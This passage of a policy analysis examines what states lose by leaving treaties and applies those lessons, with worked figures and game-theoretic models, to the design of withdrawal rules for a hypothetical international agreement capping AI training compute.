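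Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the study provides little evidence about arms control in particular. It also gives a minor technical convention the same weight as a major alliance, and leaves out states that stop complying without giving notice. Still, it is the best available estimate of the harm a state suffers from leaving a treaty when no penalty was planned. The harm is real, but it builds up over years, and a government that expected a lasting military advantage within months would probably accept it.

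### What leaving an organization costs

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) that states face consequences for leaving international organizations. Firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade them, other countries are less likely to sign treaties with them, and they are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

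*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), a chapter of the same book, finds that states that leave economic organizations suffer small material losses on average. It explains that governments choose carefully which organizations to leave, find substitutes for what they lose and, in some cases, gain from being out.

The first of those reasons should make us careful with the averages. If states leave only where the penalty is light, the average penalty among recorded exits will be low, even if the threat of a heavy penalty deters states elsewhere. Those states are still members, so they do not appear among the exits.

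A state can even benefit from threatening to leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), by the same two researchers, counts 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022, or three to four a year, and reports that about 90% of threats to leave do not end in withdrawal. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It negotiated concessions from the other members that lowered its costs, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

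About half of the states that leave an organization later return. Most exits are isolated, although the departure of an economically or politically powerful state makes others more likely. After Britain left the UN's industrial development organization in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017. A visibly painful exit can discourage other states from leaving.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that countries are no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement than others. Peacock and colleagues had found that states were much less likely to sign environmental treaties containing sanctions. Both results can hold because states that dislike enforcement may never join, leaving members that could accept it. Adding a penalty may therefore reduce the number of signatories, but drafters need not expect it to drive out the states that do join.

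### A penalty announced before a ban began

The whaling ban of 1982 is a rare case in which a government threatened a specific penalty before a stricter limit took effect. The International Whaling Commission sets its members' catch limits. A member can exempt itself from a new limit without leaving by filing an objection within a fixed period. The commission cannot impose sanctions, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986).

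On 23 July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop all commercial whaling from 1986, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. The treaty record *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* shows that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected before the deadline. Peru withdrew its objection a year later.

The penalty came from American law. If the US secretary of commerce certified that a country's fishing or whaling was undermining the commission's work, the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment required the government to cut that country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half. The Pelly Amendment also let the president restrict imports of that country's fish. Japan had a large fishing fleet off Alaska, so it stood to lose a much bigger industry than whaling.

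In November 1984 the two governments began to settle the dispute. Japan would withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States would not certify Japan in the meantime. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that a short period of limited whaling, combined with Japan's promise to withdraw its objection, did not warrant certification.

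Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law left the secretary no choice, and the lower courts agreed. In April 1985 Japan said it would withdraw its objection if a higher court reversed the decision. The Supreme Court did so on 30 June 1986, by five votes to four. Japan's objection then lapsed in stages between May 1987 and April 1988.

The threat worked partly because the United States could choose not to carry it out. If the conservation groups had won, certification would have been automatic, and Japan would have lost at least half its quota whatever it promised. The condition Japan attached to its promise suggests that it would then have kept its objection and gone on whaling. The reformers wanted automatic penalties for leaving the NPT so that governments could not fail to act. The whaling case shows a drawback of that approach, because a government that cannot waive a penalty has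 nothing to offer in exchange for compliance.

The concession was also narrower than it looked, because Japan began hunting whales under permits for scientific research, which the whaling convention allows. By 1989 the commission was criticizing Japan, Norway and Iceland for planning to kill whales under an exception to the ban, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium*.

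In 1988 the United States did certify Japan, this time over its research whaling, and withdrew Japan's fishing privileges in American waters. But it had little leverage left, because it had already given almost all the fishing there to American boats and Japan had little to lose.

Norway never withdrew its objection, so the ban does not bind it. Norway paused commercial whaling after the 1987 season and resumed in 1993. The United States certified Norway but imposed no trade sanctions. Norway did little or no fishing in American waters, so the penalty that had persuaded Japan would have done it little harm. Banning Norwegian fish would have started a trade dispute with an ally.

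Japan left the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019, after many failed attempts to negotiate a change, and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It gave up its Antarctic hunt and hunted in its own waters. Other governments criticized the decision, but none imposed sanctions.

Iceland gained an exemption from the 1982 ban on commercial whaling by leaving the International Whaling Commission and rejoining. It had not objected when the ban was adopted, but it left in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation to the ban. A treaty can prevent this by requiring returning members to accept every limit in force.

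### A penalty nobody could veto

The United States alone decided whether to penalize Japan. A single veto can normally block sanctions in the Security Council, but governments designed a way around this in Iran's case in 2015.

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Security Council Resolution 2231 suspended the UN's earlier sanctions but included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a new resolution within thirty days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution to bring the sanctions back, but members that wanted to protect Iran could not use their veto to keep the relief in place.

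The United States left the JCPOA in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members rejected the attempt, mostly because they held that a state that had quit the agreement could no longer use its procedures. The United States was therefore the first government to suffer a consequence for leaving, since nearly every other member believed it had lost its right to enforce the agreement.

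Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the nuclear deal, and they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue sanctions relief, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

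Nobody had to use a veto, because neither resolution came close to the nine votes it needed. But the procedure still changed the result, because Russia or China alone could have blocked new sanctions in an ordinary vote.

Under another clause, Resolution 2231 and its snapback procedure were due to expire on 18 October 2025. Because the procedure took thirty days, the three governments enforcing the deal had to start it by mid-September, however the talks were going, or lose the ability to impose the penalty.

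The restored resolutions included an arms embargo, restrictions on Iran's missile programme and a demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. The European Union also reinstated its own sanctions. Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals and said that an inspection arrangement it had reached with the IAEA in Cairo that month no longer applied. Russia and China called the snapback invalid and did not consider themselves bound by it.

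Their refusal showed that snapback could prevent Russia and China from stopping the sanctions from becoming law but could not make them comply. Even a penalty that returns without a vote needs governments to enforce it at ports and banks, and China was already buying most of Iran's exported oil despite American sanctions.

Snapback was a breakout penalty, but it failed to deter Iran, which had known about it since 2015 and still enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. By then the United States had restored its own sanctions, which did much of the damage Iran could expect from snapback.

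### Iran's threat to leave the NPT

Iran has remained in the NPT despite sanctions and even military attacks. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran responded by suspending its cooperation with the agency under a law that took effect in early July, before the Europeans triggered snapback.

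A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 18 June to end the war and gave themselves sixty days to reach a final agreement. President Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July, and American strikes resumed that day, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *伊朗尚未决定退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026). On 19 August, Trump announced a campaign to isolate Iran's economy.

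In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Iran faced little new risk from the referral, because the Council's old sanctions had returned a year earlier and Russia or China could veto further ones.

Iranian politicians have answered with threats to leave. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported on 20 September that members of parliament had submitted a withdrawal bill. Parliament has registered ten such proposals in all, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider leaving. Three days later a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*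 (2026).

As of late November 2026, Iran had not given notice that it would leave the NPT. On 23 November its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that nobody had informed the ministry of any decision to leave and that Iran was still a party (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). The same day, the chairman of parliament's national security committee said that members were ready to pass a bill quickly, but only once the state had decided to leave (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Even if Iran had given notice on 1 December, the treaty would have bound it until 1 March 2027.

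Iran could more easily justify leaving now than in 2012, when Joyner already thought its grounds sufficient, because two nuclear-armed states have since bombed it. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that American and Israeli actions had given Iran grounds to withdraw, and that its decision would depend on what Washington did next.

### Why a penalty loses force

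A penalty deters a state only by the amount it would add to the state's existing losses. In the earlier example of a trade cutoff, a state stood to gain 20 by leaving and to lose 30, so it would stay. Now suppose the state is already losing 25 from sanctions that other governments imposed over another dispute. Leaving would add only 5 to its losses, for a net gain of 15, so the same sanctions would no longer keep it in the treaty.

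Military threats work the same way. Suppose an attack would do a state 100 units of harm, and the state sees a 5% chance of one if it stays in the treaty and a 50% chance if it leaves. Leaving then adds 45 units of expected harm. After two attacks as a member, the state might put the chances at 60% and 80%, so leaving would add only 20. An attack can also increase what a state expects to gain by leaving, if the government concludes that only nuclear weapons would prevent another.

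Governments can leave a sanctioned state with something to lose by holding back part of a penalty or offering to lift sanctions in return for compliance. Iran wants an end to the American naval blockade and the release of its frozen assets. It might forfeit both by leaving the NPT, but that risk would deter it only if it believed it would get them by staying.

Iran is still a party, even if penalties have lost much of their force. One reason is probably that a threat to leave is useful in bargaining only until the state carries it out. Russia, one of Iran's few powerful partners, has also said it does not want Iran to leave, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Багаи*. Leaving could also look like a decision to build a bomb, which might bring heavier attacks.

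Iran also gets some of the benefits of leaving the treaty while staying in it. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that Iran says it remains committed to the treaty but cannot carry out all the usual inspection procedures after the attacks. An exit penalty does not affect a state that stays in without full inspections. A breakout penalty could in principle, but Iran has already been sanctioned and bombed.

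### Five exits from the mine ban

Iran's adversaries wanted to punish it, but states with sympathetic allies can face almost no penalty for leaving a treaty. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. In 2025 five countries that border Russia gave the required six months' notice that they were leaving. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June and left on 27 December, Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026.

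The five governments argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines across Ukraine, so they thought they were giving up a useful defence that their likely attacker had kept. The convention's obligations had been the same for years, so no reduction or deadline was approaching.

The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and many campaigners condemned the withdrawals. No government imposed sanctions, and the convention provides no penalty for leaving. The five were all members of NATO and the European Union, and most of their allies were more worried about Russia than about the convention. Lithuania had already left a similar treaty on cluster munitions that March, also without punishment. If Schmidt's average applies to the five, the other parties would ratify somewhat fewer treaties with them over the next several years,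 but it is too early to tell. The other parties may be more forgiving than average towards states that fear invasion.

The larger cost came from membership itself. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, Poland destroyed a similar number, and both now have to buy or make replacements. This is a small version of the effect intended in the MIRI draft, under which a departing state would already have given up the means to do what the treaty prohibits. But mines are cheap and simple, so the delay is short, while replacing a country's AI data centres would take much longer.

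The convention's one strict rule about leaving is that if a state is engaged in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. The rule is meant to keep the ban in force when governments are most tempted to lay mines.

Ukraine is a party, and the rule kept it from leaving while Russia was attacking it. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention does not provide for suspension, and several parties objected.

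The rule gives countries not yet at war a reason to leave early. A government that fears an invasion must give notice at least six months before the fighting starts, or it may have to fight the whole war under the ban. Because it cannot know when an invasion will come, leaving in peacetime is safer, as the five did.

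## Leaving a compute agreement before its cap falls: timing and incentives

The history of other treaties can't show how quickly a country could break out with AI chips, or how likely a response from the other members must be to deter it from leaving. A hypothetical agreement with specific, illustrative figures can show how the two are related.

### A cap that falls to a third each year

Suppose a group of states limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP in 2030 and divides the limit by three every 1 January. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals including one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. The annual cut matches the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and Thiergart cite. If that estimate holds, the best model the agreement permits will be about as capable in 2033 as in 2030.

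One party owns 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of their peak speed. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

and complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Year | Cap (FLOP) | Time to train the largest permitted model | Size of a 29-day run relative to the cap | Time to match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2030 |
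|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10^25 | 2.9 days | 10 times | 29 days |
| 2031 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 23 hours | 30 times | 9.6 days |
| 2032 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 8 hours | 90 times | 3.2 days |
| 2033 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 hours | 270 times | 1.1 days |

The last column assumes that the country's researchers keep up with the threefold annual improvement. The country buys no new chips in this example, but the cap drops further each year below what its existing chips could do. A government that left in 2030 could exceed the cap tenfold within a month, and one that left in 2033 could exceed it 270-fold.

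Besides the training run itself, a country attempting breakout would need data, preliminary experiments and engineers with recent experience at that scale, which the cap would have made scarce. But it could do much of this preparation with permitted models during the notice period.

A state that had to give up its large clusters before leaving, as *If Anyone Builds It* proposes, would need far longer to complete a large training run. A single cluster of 16 chips, at the same 40% utilization, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations and nearly five centuries to perform 10^26.

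That limit applies to each cluster, but a country could own many. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to learn to spread one training run across distant sites. They give the example of twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each, which a government might accept even if the run cost 30% more than at a single site. If a thousand clusters of 16 chips could work together with no greater loss than that, they would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about eight months. The loss would probably be much larger with such small clusters. Still, a removal rule would be safer if it also limited the total number of chips a departing state could keep.

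### What eight more months are worth

To leave before the cut of 1 January 2032, a state that must give twelve months' notice has to announce its exit by 1 January 2031, the day the previous cut takes effect. If the agreement requires only four months' notice, the state can wait until 1 September 2031.

During those eight months, a government would see how the 2031 cap affected its AI companies, whether its rivals were complying, and whether researchers had found ways to do more with less compute. Under the longer notice period, it would have to decide before it had spent any time under the 2031 cap, because the notice period is as long as the interval between cuts. If the cuts came every two years instead, a state could spend a year under one and still give twelve months' notice in time to avoid the next.

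Missing the deadline would do the state little harm, though. A government that decided on 1 June 2031 to leave, and gave twelve months' notice, would be out on 1 June 2032. It would spend five months under a cap of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and could then train a model with ninety times that much compute in a month. Five months under the tighter cap would hardly deter a government that wanted such a model badly enough to leave the agreement.

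The longer notice period gives the other parties more warning, with twelve months to prepare instead of four. But in a treaty with more than two parties, the others remain bound by the cap after one state lawfully withdraws, so a rival that wants to train a larger model must also give notice.

If a rival gives notice of withdrawal two weeks after the first state, it will be free two weeks after that state, whether the notice period is four months or twelve. If the rival waits 29 days, the first state can finish a 10^26 FLOP run on the day the rival becomes free to begin one. Drafters could remove this delay by releasing every party on the day the first one leaves, as the Washington Naval Treaty did. States that wanted to keep a cap among themselves would then need a new agreement, which they could negotiate during the notice period.

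### How likely a response has to be

Whether a state leaves depends on what it expects the others to do. Let *G* be what the state gains, compared with staying, if nobody answers its exit in time. Let *L* be what it loses, again compared with staying, if somebody does. *K* is the exit cost, which it pays in both cases, and *p* is the chance of a timely answer. On average, leaving is worth

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* − *K*

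more than staying. The state has no reason to leave when this is zero or less, which requires

*p* ≥ (*G* − *K*) / (*G* + *L*)

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for controlling the technology. The countries split the 4 equally unless one breaks out by developing AI while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. By the same method, a country gets 3.2 if it breaks out alone and 1.0 if both develop AI.

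If a state gains 0.7 (*G*) by leaving when nobody responds in time, and loses 1.5 (*L*) when others do, a 32% chance of a timely response is enough to deter exit. If leaving also brings a loss of 0.3 whether or not anyone responds, the required chance falls to 18%. If that added loss reached 0.7, the state would stay even if it was sure that nobody would respond.

The required chance of a response is only 32% because these payoffs make a race about twice as bad for the leaver as an unanswered exit is good. If the prize for an unanswered exit doubled to 1.4, the others would have to respond with a probability of 48%. With the original prize, the figure would be 58% for a state already under heavy sanctions that had only 0.5 left to lose. The prize probably grows under a falling cap, since the same chips can exceed the limit by a wider margin each year.

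The condition also assumes that the leaver prefers the agreement to a race, but a government that dislikes the next cut may no longer do so. Suppose it now values an open race 0.2 more than staying. Then it would be better off leaving even if the others were certain to respond by racing, and only an exit cost of at least 0.2 would keep it in.

### Gan's clock

The model from which these payoffs come is about a different danger, which is that one country secretly resumes work during the pause. In it, the leading country is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up with a leader that has stopped after

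*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months. Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that trails by six months but needs twelve to catch up must get roughly 80% of its initial progress from diffusion. This explains how a leader can pause for longer than its lead without losing it.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months, which, because of diminishing returns, doubles the pace of research only every year. The visible gap between the two countries does not change, but a follower that cheats later has more chips to cheat with. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after a year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

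The leader has to discover the cheating within the catch-up time of *w* months. If inspectors make an average of *m* discoveries per month, the chance that they make at least one in that time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). To keep that chance at 32% as *w* shrinks, the countries must raise *m* from 0.032 at the start to 0.067 at month 24. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Since each gains only 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries per month. That rate deters cheating only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months.

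The catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter a secret advance would cost more than the agreement is worth, so the two countries would no longer agree to pay for it. Gan concludes that such agreements can last only for a limited time.

Other assumptions move the date a great deal.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
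|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The rivals are equal, and a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

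Deterrence in this model means only that cheating isn't worth the risk. A country that misjudged the odds and cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Lowering that rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### What the model leaves out

Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are invented and that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, which matter a lot. The model also simulates the danger of AI development, and in that simulation a full race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the game. With the simulated risks in the game, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to respond is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring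 has become too expensive, so the agreement works for about four months.

The model also depends on the assumption that overtaking the leader is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats for the whole 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen position, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after restarting. A secret lead is therefore worth having only if the follower can use it before the leader regains it.

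Gan's model describes a pause, whereas the agreement in our example has a cap that falls. A cap that falls exactly as fast as algorithms improve holds capability steady, much as a pause would. Growing computing power shortens the time to break out in the model, and better algorithms shorten it in the example. But catch-up time in the model declines smoothly, with no sudden change on 1 January. The model can therefore explain why an agreement becomes harder to hold together over the years, but not why a state would leave in December rather than in January.

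Finally, Gan's cheat acts in secret, whereas a state that withdraws under a treaty's terms tells everyone. The other states then don't need to detect the exit, and detection is most of what Gan's countries are paying for. The remaining uncertainty is whether the others will respond.

### When everybody knows

In Gan's model, the leader responds to a breakout by restarting its own AI programme. It needs no one's permission, and its payoff is higher (1.0) than if it waits while its rival advances (0.6). Similarly, if a rival announced its exit, a major power that mainly fears falling behind would almost certainly resume training. A rival that expected this would have little to gain by leaving.

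A government that mainly fears the AI itself would not want to add a second dangerous model, so it would turn to sanctions or force instead. Those usually require agreement from other governments, which takes time.

Suppose the remaining parties have the same chance each month of agreeing on an effective response, starting on the day of the notice. They must agree before the leaver finishes its 29-day run, so they have about five months if the notice period is four months, and about thirteen if it is twelve.

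| Average time the others need to agree | Chance of a timely response with four months' notice | Chance with twelve months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57% | 89% |
| 12 months | 34% | 66% |
| 24 months | 19% | 42% |
| 45 months | 11% | 25% |

With Gan's payoffs, to deter exit the others need a 32% chance of acting in time if leaving costs nothing, and an 18% chance if it costs 0.3. A coalition that takes a year on average to act can just about deter exit with four months' notice. One that takes two years needs either twelve months' notice or an exit cost. The last row uses the 45 months that passed between North Korea's second notice and the first UN sanctions. At that pace, deterring exit requires both longer notice and an exit cost.

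The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the chance of a response is the same every month. That suits governments that are still working towards a decision, but not the Security Council after 2003, which acted only once North Korea had tested a bomb. If the parties to a compute agreement would likewise wait for the forbidden model to appear, the chance of a timely response is close to zero however much notice they have.

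### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a long agreement of this kind in a scenario called Plan A. It presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of the Plan A scenario's text, describes a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise together in the early 2030s. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts, and spend the following years making those systems safe. A dissatisfied government can look forward to a higher limit while the ceiling is rising, so the temptation to leave should be greatest during the pause.

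Plan A's main protection is knowing where the chips are. The two countries would send inspectors to the few companies that design and make AI chips, so that new chips went only to licensed buyers. They would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which the AI Futures Project expects would locate 98.5% of them. The owners would then move these chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could inspect, using monitoring equipment that needs another year or two of development. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1–1% added to the price of each new data centre.

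A government might have hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with them, because computing power drives most of the progress in the scenario and the project would have very little. A Chinese project would have roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world that had about 200 million at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project gives such a project less than a 10% chance of success. One reader objected that China might run it anyway, because joining the deal would slow the United States down whatever the secret project achieved.

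The estimate of hidden chips may be too low. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimates that smugglers had already brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Inspectors could not trace these chips through sales records. Many will be obsolete by 2029, and those in ordinary commercial data centres are not hard to find. But if all 660,000 were gathered in one place, they could complete the 10^26 FLOP run from our example in under five days.

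One of the plan's authors writes in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* that a breakdown of the deal seems a bigger and more underrated danger than secret projects. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's authors see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, which is a little over 6% a year if the risk is constant. Individual authors give the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening at all.

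Plan A's closest equivalent to a rule on leaving is a threat called *mutually assured compute destruction*. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted messages. China's data centres would be in Canada, and its chips would depend on messages from the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

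This is a breakout penalty rather than an exit clause. A country that wanted to leave lawfully could not, in practice, bring its chips home unless its rival agreed.

Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would stop the injured country from punishing the cheat, since the cheat could destroy the injured country's data centres in return. The injured country would be choosing between a race in which both kept their computers and a retaliation in which both lost them. In the condition above, the penalty raises *L* enormously but may lower *p* close to zero.

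The threat of mutual destruction would also be greater for China. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Each would also keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. After mutual destruction, only the stored chips would be left, and the American advantage would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to hold back, and the United States would have less reason to fear leaving.

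The reward for breaking out would rise every year, because Plan A lets computing power grow during the agreement. Forethought calculates that computing power would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, that would have taken a year at the start of the deal in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 (about 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (around 600 times faster). No notice period would help against a breakout that fast if the other parties respond only once it begins.

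Forethought would rather stop the growth in computing power first and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. That is an argument for capping the stock of chips as well as the size of training runs. The worked example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the country keeps all its chips while the cap on runs falls.

### Cancelling the next cut

When a party leaves a compute agreement just before a scheduled cut, the remaining states can object that their limit tightens just as the departing state escapes it. One remedy is a rule that cancels the next cut for all parties as soon as any of them gives notice of withdrawal. This rule would take effect sooner than the escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty, which loosened the limits only when a state outside the treaty exceeded them.

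The first case is a state that really means to leave and gives twelve months' notice on 1 January 2031. The 2032 cut does not happen, so the others may still train models of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The leaver's 29-day run is 30 times their limit instead of 90 times, which makes leaving a little less attractive, though the others are still a long way behind. If the others' deeper cut accounted for 0.2 of the leaver's gain of 0.7, the chance of a response needed to deter it would fall from 32% to 25%.

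The rule would do more to prevent panic. A government that merely suspects its rival of planning to leave may otherwise give notice itself, to avoid making the cut alone. Under the rule, it can wait, because the rival's notice would protect it automatically.

Under the cancellation rule, a state that wants to stay in the agreement but avoid the cut can give notice on 31 December 2031. This cancels the reduction due the next morning, and the state can revoke its notice in January, as the Vienna Convention allows. It never left, so there is no exit to punish, and *p* and *L* don't apply. The length of the notice period also stops mattering, because the state can wait until the day before the cut to decide. Under the original terms, it had to decide by 1 January 2031 to avoid the cut.

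Any party that would rather everyone kept the old limit than moved to the new one could do this every year. Iraq helped postpone OPEC's new quotas by threatening to leave, but it still had to persuade the other members. Under this rule, it would not have needed to. Even a country with no large data centres could stop the reduction for the United States and China. If algorithms kept improving at the assumed rate, each cancelled cut would leave the cap three times too loose, and two in a row would leave it nine times too loose.

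The rule would deter only governments that were unlikely to leave anyway. They are the ones that most want the cuts, so they would not want to lose their rivals' next reduction by giving notice.

Postponing the cut until the notice expires, instead of cancelling it, would not stop the bluff. A state could give notice just before the cut was due and revoke the notice just before it expired. This would delay the cut by almost the full notice period, so the bluff would be more valuable with twelve months' notice than with four.

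A better version would tie the relief to the departure. The cut would go ahead on schedule while the notice was running, and it would bind the departing state too. If that state left, the cap for everyone else would return to its previous level that day. If it revoked its notice, the cut would stand. If a state gave notice on 1 January 2031, its departure and the cut would fall on the same date, so the others would never have to make the reduction alone. A state that gave notice in June would be bound by the lower cap for five months before leaving. A state would gain nothing under the treaty's rules by giving a false notice, though it could still use one to pressure the others in negotiations.

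This version would still leave the remaining parties with a limit far below what the leaver's chips can do. To close the gap, they would also need an escalator clause. That clause would suit only governments that fear a rival more than they fear the AI.
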